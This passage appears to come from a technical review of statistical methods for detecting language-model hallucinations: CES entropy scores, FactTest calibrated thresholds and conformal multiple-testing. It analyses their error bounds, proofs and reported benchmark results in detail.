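- If μ > μ₀ and ζ > ζ₀, the false alarm rate is at most exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)²/(ln d)²).
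- If μ < μ₁ and ζ < ζ₁, the probability of missing a hallucination is at most F₁(ζ)^m + exp(−2m(μ₁ − μ)²/(ln d)²).
- If μ lies between μ₀ and μ₁, and ζ lies between ζ₀ and ζ₁, both error rates go to zero as m grows.

The false alarm bound uses the fact that no correct token has an entropy above ζ₀, so F₀(ζ) = 1 and the threshold is √F₀(μ). A score above this threshold requires F₀(h̄) > F₀(μ), because the other factor in the score is at most 1. Since F₀ never decreases, h̄ must then exceed μ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that h̄ exceeds μ, using the range ln d of token entropy.

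For hallucinated outputs, the score reaches the threshold whenever the average is at least μ and the maximum is at least ζ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average is below μ, and the probability that all m token entropies are at most ζ is F₁(ζ)^m. Adding the two probabilities gives the second part, and the third follows from the first two.

These bounds are very weak for answers of typical length. The table gives the false alarm bound for a threshold whose μ is 0.2 nats above the mean entropy of correct outputs.

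| Tokens in the answer | Vocabulary of 32,000 | Top 20 tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| 337 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.0001 |
| 4,030 | 0.05 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |

Computing entropy from only the 20 most likely tokens narrows its range, which reduces the 4,030 tokens derived earlier from Hoeffding's inequality to 337. Villani and colleagues had only these top 20 for the models they reached through an API. But leaving out the other tokens also lowers the entropies themselves, so a gap of 0.2 nats may be harder to find.

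Theorem 5 does not show that CES is better than the plain average, so any evidence that the maximum helps has to come from experiments. A detector that flags an answer whenever h̄ > μ flags everything that CES flags at the threshold √F₀(μ). It has the same bound on false alarms and a smaller bound on misses, because the F₁(ζ)^m term is absent. The proof of the false alarm bound works for any non-decreasing function F₀ with values between 0 and 1, not only the distribution of correct outputs.

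The paper gives a second bound on misses for thresholds with c > F₀(μ₁), but the proof contains an error. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the event that h̄ is below F₀⁻¹(c), the point at which F₀ reaches c. When c > F₀(μ₁), this point is above μ₁, so the event is likely and the inequality doesn't bound its probability. The bound is correct when c < F₀(μ₁), and then it involves only the mean.

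### Does the test need a higher endpoint?

In their discussion, Villani and colleagues claim that the test has power whenever hallucinated outputs have a higher mean or maximum entropy. But the third part of the theorem requires both μ₁ > μ₀ and ζ₁ > ζ₀, because both intervals must be non-empty. That would be a serious restriction, since calibration data cannot establish where an endpoint lies.

The paper doesn't establish which of the two versions is right, but the following argument does when F₀ is continuous. For correct outputs, F₀(h_max) is at most u with probability u^m, so it tends to 1 as the answer gets longer. For hallucinated outputs, h_max approaches ζ₁, so F₀(h_max) also tends to 1 if ζ₁ is at least ζ₀. The average entropy tends to μ₀ for correct outputs and μ₁ for hallucinated ones. The score therefore tends to √F₀(μ₀) and √F₀(μ₁) respectively, and neither endpoint appears in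 these limits.

If only the endpoint is higher, the two limits are equal. With any fixed threshold other than this limit, the detector ends up flagging all long answers or none, whether or not they are hallucinated.

Suppose that the entropies of correct tokens are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5 nats and those of hallucinated tokens are uniform between 0 and 2. Both means are 1, and both scores tend to 0.71 as the answer gets longer. Adjusting the threshold to the length of the answer to hold the false alarm rate at 5% gives a power of about 21%, and only because the hallucinated averages have a larger variance. A rule that flags any answer with a token above 1.5 nats has no false alarms and catches 99.7% of hallucinations at 20 tokens. The maximum has little influence on CES because it changes the score by order 1/m, while random variation in the average changes it by order 1/√m.

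A higher mean, however, can be enough without a higher endpoint. Take ζ₁ = ζ₀, choose μ between μ₀ and μ₁ with F₀(μ) < F₀(μ₁), and set c = √F₀(μ). The false alarm bound holds as before. For the misses, the same threshold can be written using a μ′ between μ and μ₁ with F₀(μ′) > F₀(μ), and a ζ′ with F₀(ζ′) = F₀(μ)/F₀(μ′). This ratio is below 1, so ζ′ lies below the common endpoint and the second part of the theorem applies. Both of its terms go to zero.

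If hallucinated outputs have a higher mean but a lower endpoint, the score still separates them from correct outputs in the limit, as long as F₀(μ₁)F₀(ζ₁) is greater than F₀(μ₀). Requiring both a higher mean and a higher endpoint is therefore stricter than necessary. Requiring either one is too weak, because an endpoint shift alone gives no consistent power.

### Longer answers and false alarms

The score depends on answer length even among correct outputs, so a given score does not mean the same thing for every answer, despite the word "calibrated" in the name. If F₀ is continuous, F₀(h) is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single correct token. The largest of m independent uniform values averages m/(m + 1), so F₀(h_max) averages 0.80 for an answer of 4 tokens, 0.94 for 15 and 0.99 for 100. The average rises because longer answers contain more chances for a high value, not because the model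 is less certain.

The other factor, F₀(h̄), also changes as the answer gets longer. It compares an average with the distribution of single-token entropies, and averages vary less than single values, so the factor settles near F₀(μ₀).

The effect on the false alarm rate depends on the threshold c. With a single token, the mean and the maximum coincide, so the score is uniform and the false alarm rate is 1 − c. As answers get longer, the rate approaches 0 if c is above √F₀(μ₀) and 1 if c is below it. If the entropies of correct tokens roughly follow an exponential distribution, √F₀(μ₀) is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.85, the false alarm rate then falls from 15% at one token to less than 1% at a hundred. With a threshold of 0.75, it rises from 25% to about 95% over the same range.

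If tokens are i.i.d., this can be fixed by raising the second factor to the power m, which makes it uniform for correct outputs of every length. This would also preserve the signal from a higher endpoint, because F₀(h_max)^m would equal 1 for any hallucinated output with a token entropy above ζ₀. Villani and colleagues did not test this version. Instead, they split their answers into three length groups and found an AUROC above 0.5 in each, with better results for longer answers. The AUROC measures the ranking within a group, so it doesn't show whether one threshold gives the same false alarm rate in all three.

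In practice, they suggest using held-out labelled outputs to choose the threshold with the highest power among those whose observed false alarm rate is at most α. Each observation is then a whole answer, so the i.i.d. assumption about tokens is no longer necessary, and the DKW margins for a calibration set apply directly to the scores. The false alarm rate is an average over the mix of answer lengths in the calibration set. An operator who needs the same rate for short and long answers has to set a separate threshold for each length group, with enough correct outputs in every group.

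### The same theorem for repeated answers

The proof of Theorem 5 uses only that the scores are i.i.d. and lie in a known interval, so it also applies to scores other than entropies. Suppose a system samples m further answers to the same prompt and scores each from 0 to 1 for how much it contradicts the main answer. The reference distribution is then the distribution of these scores for correct outputs, and the range of the scores is 1 instead of ln d. With a margin of 0.2, bounding the false alarm rate at 5% therefore takes the 38 samples computed earlier instead of 4,030 tokens.

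Independence is also easier to defend, because fresh answers to one prompt are i.i.d. by construction, unlike successive tokens. F₀ would have to be the same for every prompt, but it varies between prompts. When the model consistently gives the right date for the Suez Canal, nearly all scores are close to 0, whereas in the earlier example with mixed answers, the correct answer, 1869, had a suspicion score of about 0.45.

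The maximum would probably contribute little, because one contradicting sample brings it close to 1 even for a correct answer, as in the Suez example. The test would then depend on the difference in means, and the system would have to generate 38 extra answers, whereas the main attraction of CES is that it needs only one.

### Results on ten models

Villani and colleagues tested CES on ten models and eight datasets, which cover general knowledge, biomedical questions, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Seven of the datasets have 500 questions each, and one has 300. GPT-4.1-nano labelled the answers of the six open-weight models, and GPT-5.4, a larger and newer OpenAI model, labelled those of the four API models.

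| Method | Answers per question | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding regression | several | 0.665 |
| CES, unsupervised | 1 | 0.653 |
| Average token entropy | 1 | 0.652 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.652 |
| Kernel language entropy, three variants | several | 0.647–0.651 |
| Answer length alone | 1 | 0.562 |

Embedding regression uses vector representations of the sampled answers. Kernel language entropy is related to semantic entropy but uses graded similarities instead of clusters. Average token entropy is called length-normalised entropy in the paper.

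CES has a median AUROC 0.001 higher than average entropy, which is one of its two components. The gain is fairly consistent. CES had the highest AUROC of seven single-answer methods in 43 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, and its advantage over average entropy was statistically significant in a paired test. The difference is negligible for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because either method ranks a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a correct one about 65% of the time.

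The individual results range from 0.499 for Llama-2-7B on open-domain questions, which is chance level, to 0.792 for Llama-3-8B on arithmetic word problems.

These figures are also in-sample, because Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference distribution and compute the AUROC. The resulting bias is probably small, since the unsupervised version uses no labels and performs about as well as the supervised one. The choice of formula also biases the results upward. Villani and colleagues compared 44 combinations of the mean, median, maximum and quartiles on the same 80 experiments and kept the best, so a lead of 0.001 could easily be partly due to that selection.

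The CES paper describes CES as statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample several answers. The claim relies on average ranks among 17 methods, where two ranks have to differ by 2.78 to count as different. CES had an average rank of 6.29, and the best method had 6.16. But average entropy and perplexity, at 8.20, are also within 2.78 of the best. By this criterion, those two older methods are indistinguishable from the sampling methods too, so the result is a weak argument for CES in particular. Failing to find a difference also does not show that two methods perform equally well.

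P(True), the probability that the model itself assigns to its answer being true, often did worse than chance on the older open models. On GPT-4o-mini it beat CES on seven of the eight datasets, scoring 0.850 against 0.698 on the biomedical questions. For a model like GPT-4o-mini, P(True) is probably worth trying first because it takes only one more pass through the model, although it has no error bound of its own.

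The low AUROC is about what we would expect from such a small signal. In the median experiment, the mean token entropies of hallucinated and correct outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If tokens were independent and their averages roughly normal, the average over ten tokens would have an AUROC of about 0.67. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it would detect about 15% of hallucinations. Getting both error rates down to 5% would take about 290 tokens, which is far fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires but far more than these answers contain. Villani and colleagues warn that CES loses power below ten tokens.

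### A check on synthetic answers

Real answers were too short to show the exponential decline in error rates that the theorem predicts, so Villani and colleagues made artificial sequences. They split the token entropies from all their experiments into two pools, one from correct outputs and one from hallucinated outputs. From each pool they drew 1,000 sequences at each length between 5 and 5,000 tokens. They built the reference distribution from 30% of the correct pool and set the threshold to maximise power minus false alarm rate for 50-token sequences.

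Both error rates fell roughly exponentially with sequence length and stayed below the theoretical bounds. They were 30–40% at around 10 tokens and below 0.1% by 1,000 tokens. With 1,000 sequences per class, even zero errors would only show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%.

Random draws from a pool are i.i.d. by design, so the experiment confirms the theorem in a setting where its main assumption holds. It does not test whether the tokens in a real 1,000-token answer behave like 1,000 independent draws.

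Pooling across models could also make the error rates in the synthetic test lower than those an operator would see when running a single model. On average, the open-weight models hallucinated in 35% of their answers and the API models in 21%, so the hallucinated pool contains a larger share of open-weight answers. If those models also have higher token entropies in general, part of the difference between the pools comes from which model wrote the text.

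### Evidence from newer models

The models were not recent when the paper appeared. The newest belong to the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. The six open-weight models have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and three of them (Falcon-7B and two versions of Llama 2) date from 2023.

No independent replication of CES appears to have been published. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) audits four detectors on small compressed models that run on a user's device. The four include semantic entropy and a baseline that uses average token probabilities, but not CES. Other papers have tested token entropy alone, mostly with weaker results. In *BEACON* (2026), raw token entropy had an AUROC of 0.544, and semantic entropy reached only 0.595 on the same test data. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) reports averages of 0.541 for Gemma-4-26B and 0.639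 for OLMoE over five datasets. Those two figures measure detection of individual hallucinated tokens, so they are not directly comparable with scores for whole answers.

Further evidence supports using the maximum. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that the highest entropy in an answer generally separated hallucinated from correct outputs better than the lowest. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) analysed 1,228 answers to questions about images by Qwen3-VL-8B, 763 of which contained hallucinations. The hallucinated answers had more entropy spikes, larger maximum jumps in entropy from one token to the next, and longer stretches of low entropy. Jumps and stretches depend on the order of the tokens, which CES does not use, since shuffling an answer's entropies changes neither their mean nor their maximum.

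This kind of test cannot detect errors that the model makes confidently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token uncertainty with disagreement among several sampled answers, but consistently confident hallucinations remain hard to identify.

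## FactTest: a threshold that limits how often hallucinations are accepted

FactTest, which Nie and colleagues first posted in November 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is a rule for setting a threshold on any score the operator already has. Higher scores mean more certainty, so the system releases an answer if its score is above the threshold and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The null hypothesis is that the answer is wrong, so FactTest limits how often hallucinations are accepted, whereas CES limits false alarms. The CES limit is proven only if an answer's tokens behave like independent draws, while FactTest's proof assumes nothing about tokens.

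### Choosing the threshold

The operator runs the model on a calibration set of questions with known answers and discards every question the model got right, leaving n₀ wrong answers. The operator then sorts the scores of these answers from lowest to highest, T₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ T₍ₙ₀₎, and uses the k-th lowest, T₍ₖ₎, as the threshold.

To find k, let s be the score that separates the top α of all wrong answers from the rest. If the threshold is at or above s, the system accepts at most a share α of hallucinations. The threshold can fall below s only if at least k of the n₀ calibration scores do. Each score falls below s with probability at most 1 − α, independently of the others, so the probability of this is at most the binomial sum

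v(k) = Σ C(n₀, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n₀ − j), for j from k to n₀.

The operator takes the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. The accepted-hallucination rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Since k depends only on n₀, α and δ, the operator can compute it before seeing any scores.

Tong, Feng and Li proposed this rule in 2018 for Neyman–Pearson classification, and Vovk had used a similar technique in conformal prediction in 2012. Nie and colleagues show that the two approaches lead to the same decisions.

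The strictest threshold the data can supply is the highest score of any wrong answer, k = n₀, for which v(n₀) = (1 − α)^n₀. This is at most δ when

n₀ ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the smallest usable calibration set has 59 wrong answers. With 58 or fewer, FactTest sets the threshold to infinity and the system refuses every question. The guarantee still holds, and in this sense the method "works for any number of human-annotated samples". Lowering α to 0.01 raises the minimum to 299.

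Calibration uses only wrong answers, so a more accurate model needs more calibration questions. At the median hallucination rate of 27% that Villani and colleagues found, collecting 59 wrong answers takes about 219 questions on average. At the lowest rate they found, 4%, it takes 1,475.

A larger calibration set allows a less strict threshold. The table uses α = δ = 0.05, and its last column assumes that no two scores are tied.

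| Wrong answers in the calibration set | How many may score above the threshold | Accepted-hallucination rate, averaged over calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | system refuses everything | 0% |
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 93 | 1 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% |

With 1,000 scores, the DKW inequality would allow only 11 above the threshold for the same limit and confidence, because it must hold for every threshold, not only the one the rule selects.

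### A small example

Suppose an operator accepts looser limits, α = 0.20 and δ = 0.10, and asks a model 50 history questions. The model gets 20 wrong. The binomial sums are v(20) = 0.012, v(19) = 0.069 and v(18) = 0.206. The smallest k with a sum of at most 0.10 is 19, so the threshold is the second-highest score among the wrong answers.

Suppose the score is the average entailment score over ten further answers, and the three highest scores among the wrong answers are 0.96, 0.88 and 0.81. The threshold is then 0.88. The false Suez date scores 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the system refuses to answer. If all ten further answers repeated the false date, the system would release it. The guarantee allows such mistakes for up to one wrong answer in five.

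Only one of the 20 wrong calibration answers, or 5%, scores above the threshold, although the limit is 20%. The gap is this large because there are so few wrong answers to calibrate on.

### What the confidence level refers to

Once the operator has set the threshold, the accepted-hallucination rate is fixed but unknown, and it depends on the calibration set used. The theorem guarantees that at most a share δ of possible calibration sets lead to a rate above α. The operator cannot tell from the calibration scores alone whether theirs is one of those sets. The theorem also does not give the probability that any particular answer is right.

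Ordinary conformal prediction, applied to the wrong answers, limits the rate at which they are accepted only on average over calibration sets. With 59 wrong answers and α = 0.05, it would use the 57th lowest score as the threshold. The rate would average exactly 5% but exceed 5% for about 43% of calibration sets. FactTest uses the 59th lowest score, which reduces that share to 4.8%. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the system for a year probably cares more about the rate at that one threshold than about the average over calibration sets.

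The variation can be large in practice. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes a method that removes doubtful claims from an answer and has a guarantee that holds on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves, the average share of factual outputs was very close to the target. But the standard deviation across splits was about 0.09, partly because the test halves were limited in size.

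### Why the score needs no upper limit

The proof depends only on how many scores fall below s, not on how large the scores are. Replacing every score by its cube or its exponential would not change any decision. FactTest therefore works with scores that have no upper bound, which Hoeffding's inequality does not allow, and it doesn't need an estimate of a right endpoint.

The error limit also doesn't depend on the distribution of scores among correct answers, so it doesn't require correct and hallucinated outputs to differ in the mean or endpoint of their scores. It holds even if the score is a random number, in which case the system would accept at most 5% of the wrong answers but only about the same share of the correct ones.

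The proof assumes that the wrong answers in the calibration set and the wrong answers in use are i.i.d. draws from one distribution. The operator must also fix the score before calibrating, so any classifier that computes it must be trained on separate data. The calibration labels must be correct, since errors in them can move the threshold. Tokens within an answer may depend on each other in any way, because each question contributes a single score.

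The limit applies to the average over all wrong answers, so hallucinations may be accepted much more often on some topics than on others. Ye, Pan and Li similarly argue in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that conformal methods with a single threshold can give hard prompts too little protection.

### How many correct answers the system refuses

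A second theorem deals with false alarms, which here means refusing correct answers. Let η be the true probability that a given answer to a given question is correct. An operator who knew η would release an answer when η exceeds some cut-off τ, chosen so that a share α of wrong answers gets through. No other rule with the same limit refuses fewer correct answers. Nie and colleagues bound how much worse FactTest does than this ideal rule, under four conditions:

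- the scores of wrong answers have a continuous distribution, so there are no ties;
- n₀ is at least some constant times ln(1/δ)/α;
- some increasing transformation of the score is within ε of η for every question and answer;
- τ + e is below 1, where e is 2ε plus a correction for the finite calibration set.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the additional share of correct answers refused is then at most a constant times

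ξ √(α ln(1/δ)/n₀) + (1 − p) e G(e) / (p (1 − τ − e)²).

Here p is the model's overall accuracy, ξ is τ(1 − p)/((1 − τ)p), and G(e) is the share of wrong answers for which η lies within e of τ. The first term comes from the limited number of wrong answers and shrinks as n₀ grows. The second comes mainly from the score, and more calibration data cannot correct a poor score because it reduces e only to 2ε.

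This result is much weaker than the limit on accepted hallucinations. Its constants are unspecified, so an operator can't use it to calculate a refusal rate, and nobody can check the third condition without knowing η. The comparison is also with the ideal rule, which may itself refuse most correct answers if the model's right and wrong answers are hard to tell apart.

The condition on ties fails for one of the scores in the paper's experiments, the entropy of the answer frequencies among a few samples. Five samples can agree or disagree in only seven patterns, so this score takes at most seven values. The error limit still holds because the system releases only answers that score strictly above the threshold, but the operator can no longer adjust the threshold finely. For OpenLLaMA-7B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the measured rate of accepted hallucinations was 2.25% whether the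 limit was 5% or 10%. If more than a share α of wrong answers came with five identical samples, a large calibration set would almost certainly put the threshold at the maximum score, and the system would answer nothing.

### Measured error rates

Nie and colleagues tested FactTest mainly on five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families of 2023. The ParaRel and HotpotQA datasets require short free-form answers, while WiCE and FEVER are multiple-choice tasks about whether evidence supports a claim. An answer counted as correct if its first few tokens contained the reference answer or, for multiple choice, if the chosen option matched it. Each model gave its main answer at temperature 0, which makes the answer deterministic, and 5, 10 or 15 further answers at temperature 0.7. The scores were the negatives of answer-frequency entropy, semantic entropy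 and, for the free-form questions only, kernel language entropy.

The table shows selected results with 15 samples and a 5% limit. The last column is an approximation calculated from the other figures. For similar runs where the paper reports this share directly, the same calculation comes within about three percentage points of the reported value.

| Dataset and model | Entropy used | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on released answers | Accepted-hallucination rate | Share of questions answered |
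|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-13B | Kernel | 42.2% | 83.8% | 3.3% | 12% |
| HotpotQA, OpenLLaMA-7B | Kernel | 28.6% | 60.7% | 2.7% | 5% |
| WiCE, LLaMA-13B | Semantic | 56.9% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 1% |
| FEVER, OpenLLaMA-3B | Semantic | 39.7% | 83.9% | 5.0% | 19% |
| FEVER, LLaMA-7B | Semantic | 36.0% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 5% |

The measured rate exceeded 5% in ten of the 78 combinations of model, dataset, score and sample count. This doesn't by itself contradict the theorem, which allows the true rate to exceed 5% for some unlucky calibration sets, and a finite test set adds noise. The highest rate was 6.9% on WiCE, where 18 of 259 wrong answers were accepted. A true rate of 5% would give 13 on average.

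The results on FEVER are harder to explain by chance. With LLaMA-7B, five samples and answer-frequency entropy, FactTest accepted 6.0% of about 6,400 wrong answers, and noise in the test set alone would rarely move a true rate of 5% that far. When the limit was 10%, seven of the nine results with semantic entropy on FEVER exceeded it, although they share the same questions and so are not independent evidence. The calibration questions came from the training set, and the most likely cause seems to be a difference between them and the test questions. The paper does not state the δ it used, so we can't calculate how many results to expect above the limit.

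With entropy scores, FactTest met the 5% limit mostly by refusing many answers. On ParaRel with 15 samples, it refused 85–92% of the correct answers when using semantic entropy or answer-frequency entropy, depending on the model. Nie and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict correctness from the model's internal activations and token probabilities. With this score, the system refused 35–44% of the correct answers, and the accepted-hallucination rate was 3–4%. The limit was the same for all these scores, so almost all of FactTest's practical value comes from the score. Operators with access to a model's activations would benefit from trying a trained score like this one first.

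Fine-tuning also helped. The researchers trained models on half of the ParaRel training data and calibrated on the other half. With a 5% limit, the systems answered 17–18% of questions with 94–96% accuracy. Relaxing the limit to 15% let them answer 46–47% of questions with 90–93% accuracy.

FactTest also beat SelfCheckGPT on accuracy in most of the comparisons, but part of its lead came from the threshold. The researchers ran SelfCheckGPT with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which accepted 83–92% of the hallucinations on three commercial models. On ParaRel with OpenLLaMA-3B, the fixed cut-off gave an accuracy of 53.6%. Using the same contradiction score inside FactTest with a 5% limit gave 61.8%, compared with 67.3% for semantic entropy.

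The theorem doesn't require the score to come from the model that wrote the answer. For GPT-4o and other models behind an API, Nie and colleagues computed the entropy of OpenLLaMA-7B's answers to the same questions. With a 10% limit on the rate of accepted hallucinations, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ParaRel from 66.4% to 82.8%, and the measured rate was 8%. Such a score reflects how hard a question is for a small model from 2023, so it is probably little help in detecting mistakes that occur only on questions too hard for that model. Those mistakes matter more for the much stronger models now in use.

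### Accuracy is not what the theorem limits

The FactTest abstract reports an accuracy improvement of over 40%, meaning percentage points on the questions the system chose to answer. The theorem limits the share of hallucinations that the system releases, but users see the share of released answers that are hallucinated, which also depends on how often the model is wrong before filtering.

Take a system that releases exactly 5% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, and give it 1,000 questions.

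| Model's error rate before filtering | Wrong answers released | Correct answers released | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 180 | 97% |
| 30% | 15 | 140 | 90% |
| 60% | 30 | 80 | 73% |
| 90% | 45 | 20 | 31% |

The guarantee holds in every row, including the last, where more than two-thirds of the released answers are false. An operator could calibrate on questions with a 30% error rate, see 90% accuracy among the released answers, and then receive much harder questions from users. If the wrong answers kept the same distribution of scores, the 5% limit would still hold while accuracy fell to 31%.

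Filtering improves accuracy only if the system releases a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. On FEVER with LLaMA-7B, the system using semantic entropy released 4.95% of the wrong answers, within the limit, but only about 4.4% of the correct ones. Its accuracy was therefore 33.3%, lower than the 36.0% the model achieved by answering everything. A stricter threshold would not necessarily have helped, because raising the threshold also removes correct answers. Doing so never increases the number of accepted hallucinations, but Nie and colleagues found that accuracy did not always rise with the threshold.

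High accuracy can also rest on very few answers. LLaMA-13B answered 413 of the 958 WiCE questions wrongly, and the system accepted a measured 0.24% of these wrong answers, which is one answer. Since 90% of the accepted answers were correct, it must have accepted only ten. With nine correct out of ten, the true accuracy could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence, not far above the 57% without a filter.

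### Calibrating on different questions from those in use

Labelled questions like those in deployment may be scarce, so Nie and colleagues extend FactTest to covariate shift, where the mix of questions and answers changes but the probability that a given answer to a given question is correct does not. The extension uses a density ratio w, which measures how much more common a particular wrong answer is in deployment than in the calibration data. The theorem assumes that the operator knows w and that w never exceeds some finite number B.

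The operator then uses rejection sampling. For each wrong calibration answer, the operator draws a random number uniformly between 0 and B and keeps the answer if the number is at most w, which happens with probability w/B. The kept answers have the same distribution as wrong answers in deployment, so applying the binomial rule to them gives the same guarantee.

Suppose medical questions account for 10% of the wrong answers in calibration but half of those in deployment, and trivia questions account for the rest. The ratio of deployment share to calibration share is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for medicine and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for trivia. With B = 5, the operator keeps every wrong medical answer and about one in nine wrong trivia answers. Of 300 wrong answers, about 60 remain (30 of each kind), which is barely enough for α = δ = 0.05. On average, a share 1/B of the wrong answers remains, so a large B leaves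 few for calibration.

The condition on B also rules out some shifts. If the calibration source had no medical questions, the ratio for such questions would be infinite, and reweighting the trivia questions could not make up for the missing medical ones.

In the experiment, Nie and colleagues calibrated on ParaRel questions from 15 subject domains and tested on about 12,000 questions from 16 others. They report that the method kept the error within its limit, but the theorem doesn't cover their procedure. They estimated the ratio with a logistic regression on the words of the questions and set B to the 90th percentile of the estimated ratios. About a tenth of the ratios therefore exceeded B, and the questions most typical of the new domains remained under-represented.

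To estimate the density ratio, they also labelled the model's answers to 1,000 questions from the new domains. If the model got at least 59 wrong, they could have applied the basic version of FactTest directly to those answers, which would have given an exact guarantee for the new domains without needing the ratio.

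## Combining several scores with conformal p-values

FactTest works with any score, but its usefulness depends on picking a good one, and the best score differs between models and datasets. Li and colleagues avoid having to choose one by computing several scores for each prompt and combining them in a single test. They posted the method in August 2025 and published it in Findings of ACL in July 2026. Their null hypothesis is that the prompt is unlikely to lead to a hallucination, so the test limits the rate of false alarms.

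The method comes from image classification. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues developed it in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) to recognise inputs on which a neural network can't be trusted, such as a photo of a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. The journal version is *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (2023). Li and colleagues kept the algorithm and theorem but replaced the scores.

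### Ranking a new prompt among correct ones

The operator collects n correct prompts (by default, those with at least 18 of 20 sampled answers accepted) as a calibration set and computes K scores from each prompt's answers, all oriented so that higher means more suspicious. For a new prompt, each score gets the conformal p-value

(1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

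If 5 of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 6/1,000 = 0.006, because the new prompt is counted too. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for a prompt the model answers correctly, so the probability that its p-value is t or less is at most t. Ties can only raise the p-value. The method doesn't require an upper limit on the scores or calibration prompts that led to hallucinations.

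### Why the smallest p-value is not enough

Suppose an operator computes four scores for each prompt and flags the prompt if the smallest of the four p-values is 0.10 or less. Each score alone would raise false alarms on 10% of correct prompts. If the scores were independent, the combined false alarm rate would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. It would be 40% in the worst case, where no two scores raise a false alarm on the same prompt, and 10% if all four were copies of one score. The rate for scores computed from the same 20 answers is probably somewhere between 10% and 40%, but the operator doesn't know where.

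Adding the scores leaves only one test, but the sum can hide evidence that the individual scores contain. Magesh and colleagues give the example of two independent scores that each have a standard normal distribution for trustworthy inputs. If an untrustworthy input raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their sum has the same distribution as for a trustworthy input. A test on the sum with a false alarm rate of 10% then has a power of 10%, while testing the scores separately at 5% each gives a power of about 26%.

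### Thresholds that rise with the rank

The combined test sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with

α_j = αj / ((1 + ε) K H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

The test flags the prompt if any p-value is at or below its own threshold. This is a procedure that Benjamini and Yekutieli published in 2001 for dependent tests, except for the factor 1 + ε.

With four scores, H is 25/12. For α = 0.10 and ε = 2, the thresholds are exactly 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. Suppose the system samples 20 answers to the Suez Canal question and compares them with 999 correct calibration prompts. The four scores below come from the first version of the paper, and the counts are invented. Alpha semantic entropy clusters the answers with a different, partly random procedure. The spectral eigenvalue score treats the answers as nodes in a graph linked by similarity and roughly counts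 their distinct meanings.

| Score | Calibration prompts at least as high | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral eigenvalue | 5 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Semantic entropy | 8 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 10 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Lexical similarity, reversed | 60 | 0.061 | 0.016 |

The test flags the prompt because the third p-value is below its threshold, although the first two are above theirs. None of the three moderately unusual scores would have been enough to flag the prompt on its own.

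### Why the scores may depend on each other

The factor H accounts for any dependence between the scores, including dependence from computing them all from the same answers. To see why, suppose a correct prompt triggers a false alarm, and let ℓ be the highest rank at which a p-value meets its threshold. Exactly ℓ scores then have p-values at or below α_ℓ, and we can assign each of them 1/ℓ of the false alarm. A p-value between α_(j−1) and α_j can be in this group only if ℓ is at least j, so its share is at most 1/j.

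The false alarm rate is therefore at most the sum, over all scores and all j, of 1/j times the probability that the score's p-value falls between α_(j−1) and α_j. For a uniform p-value, that probability is α/((1 + ε)KH) for every j. Summing the weighted terms over the K scores and K intervals gives α/(1 + ε). This bound does not depend on the joint distribution of the scores, because each term involves only one score.

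Without H, the thresholds are those of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the false alarm rate at α if the scores are independent. For four scores with arbitrary dependence, the argument above only limits the rate to 25/12 times α, or 20.8% for α = 0.10. Some forms of positive dependence also make H unnecessary. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) finds that when many new inputs share one calibration set, Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid but Fisher's method, which multiplies p-values, does not. As Magesh and colleagues point out, the Benjamini–Hochberg result requires independent test statistics, so it does not cover several scores for one input, which are not independent.

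### What the theorem guarantees

By the argument above, setting ε = 0 already keeps the false alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, at or below α, whatever their size. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee that, like FactTest's, is conditional on the operator's own calibration set.

For a fixed calibration set, let r_j be the probability that a correct prompt's p-value for one score is at most α_j. r_j is above α_j if the calibration scores happen to be low. When the prompts are i.i.d. and the score has a continuous distribution, r_j follows a Beta distribution over calibration sets with parameters a_j and n + 1 − a_j, where a_j is (n + 1)α_j rounded down. The theorem assumes that n is large enough that, for every j, r_j is at most 1 + ε times its mean with probability at least 1 − δ/K². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false alarm rate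 for that set is at most α.

There are K² combinations of score and threshold, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. If none fails, every term in the earlier sum grows by at most a factor of 1 + ε, so the bound on the sum rises from α/(1 + ε) to α. A larger ε makes the condition easier to meet with few calibration prompts, but it lowers every threshold.

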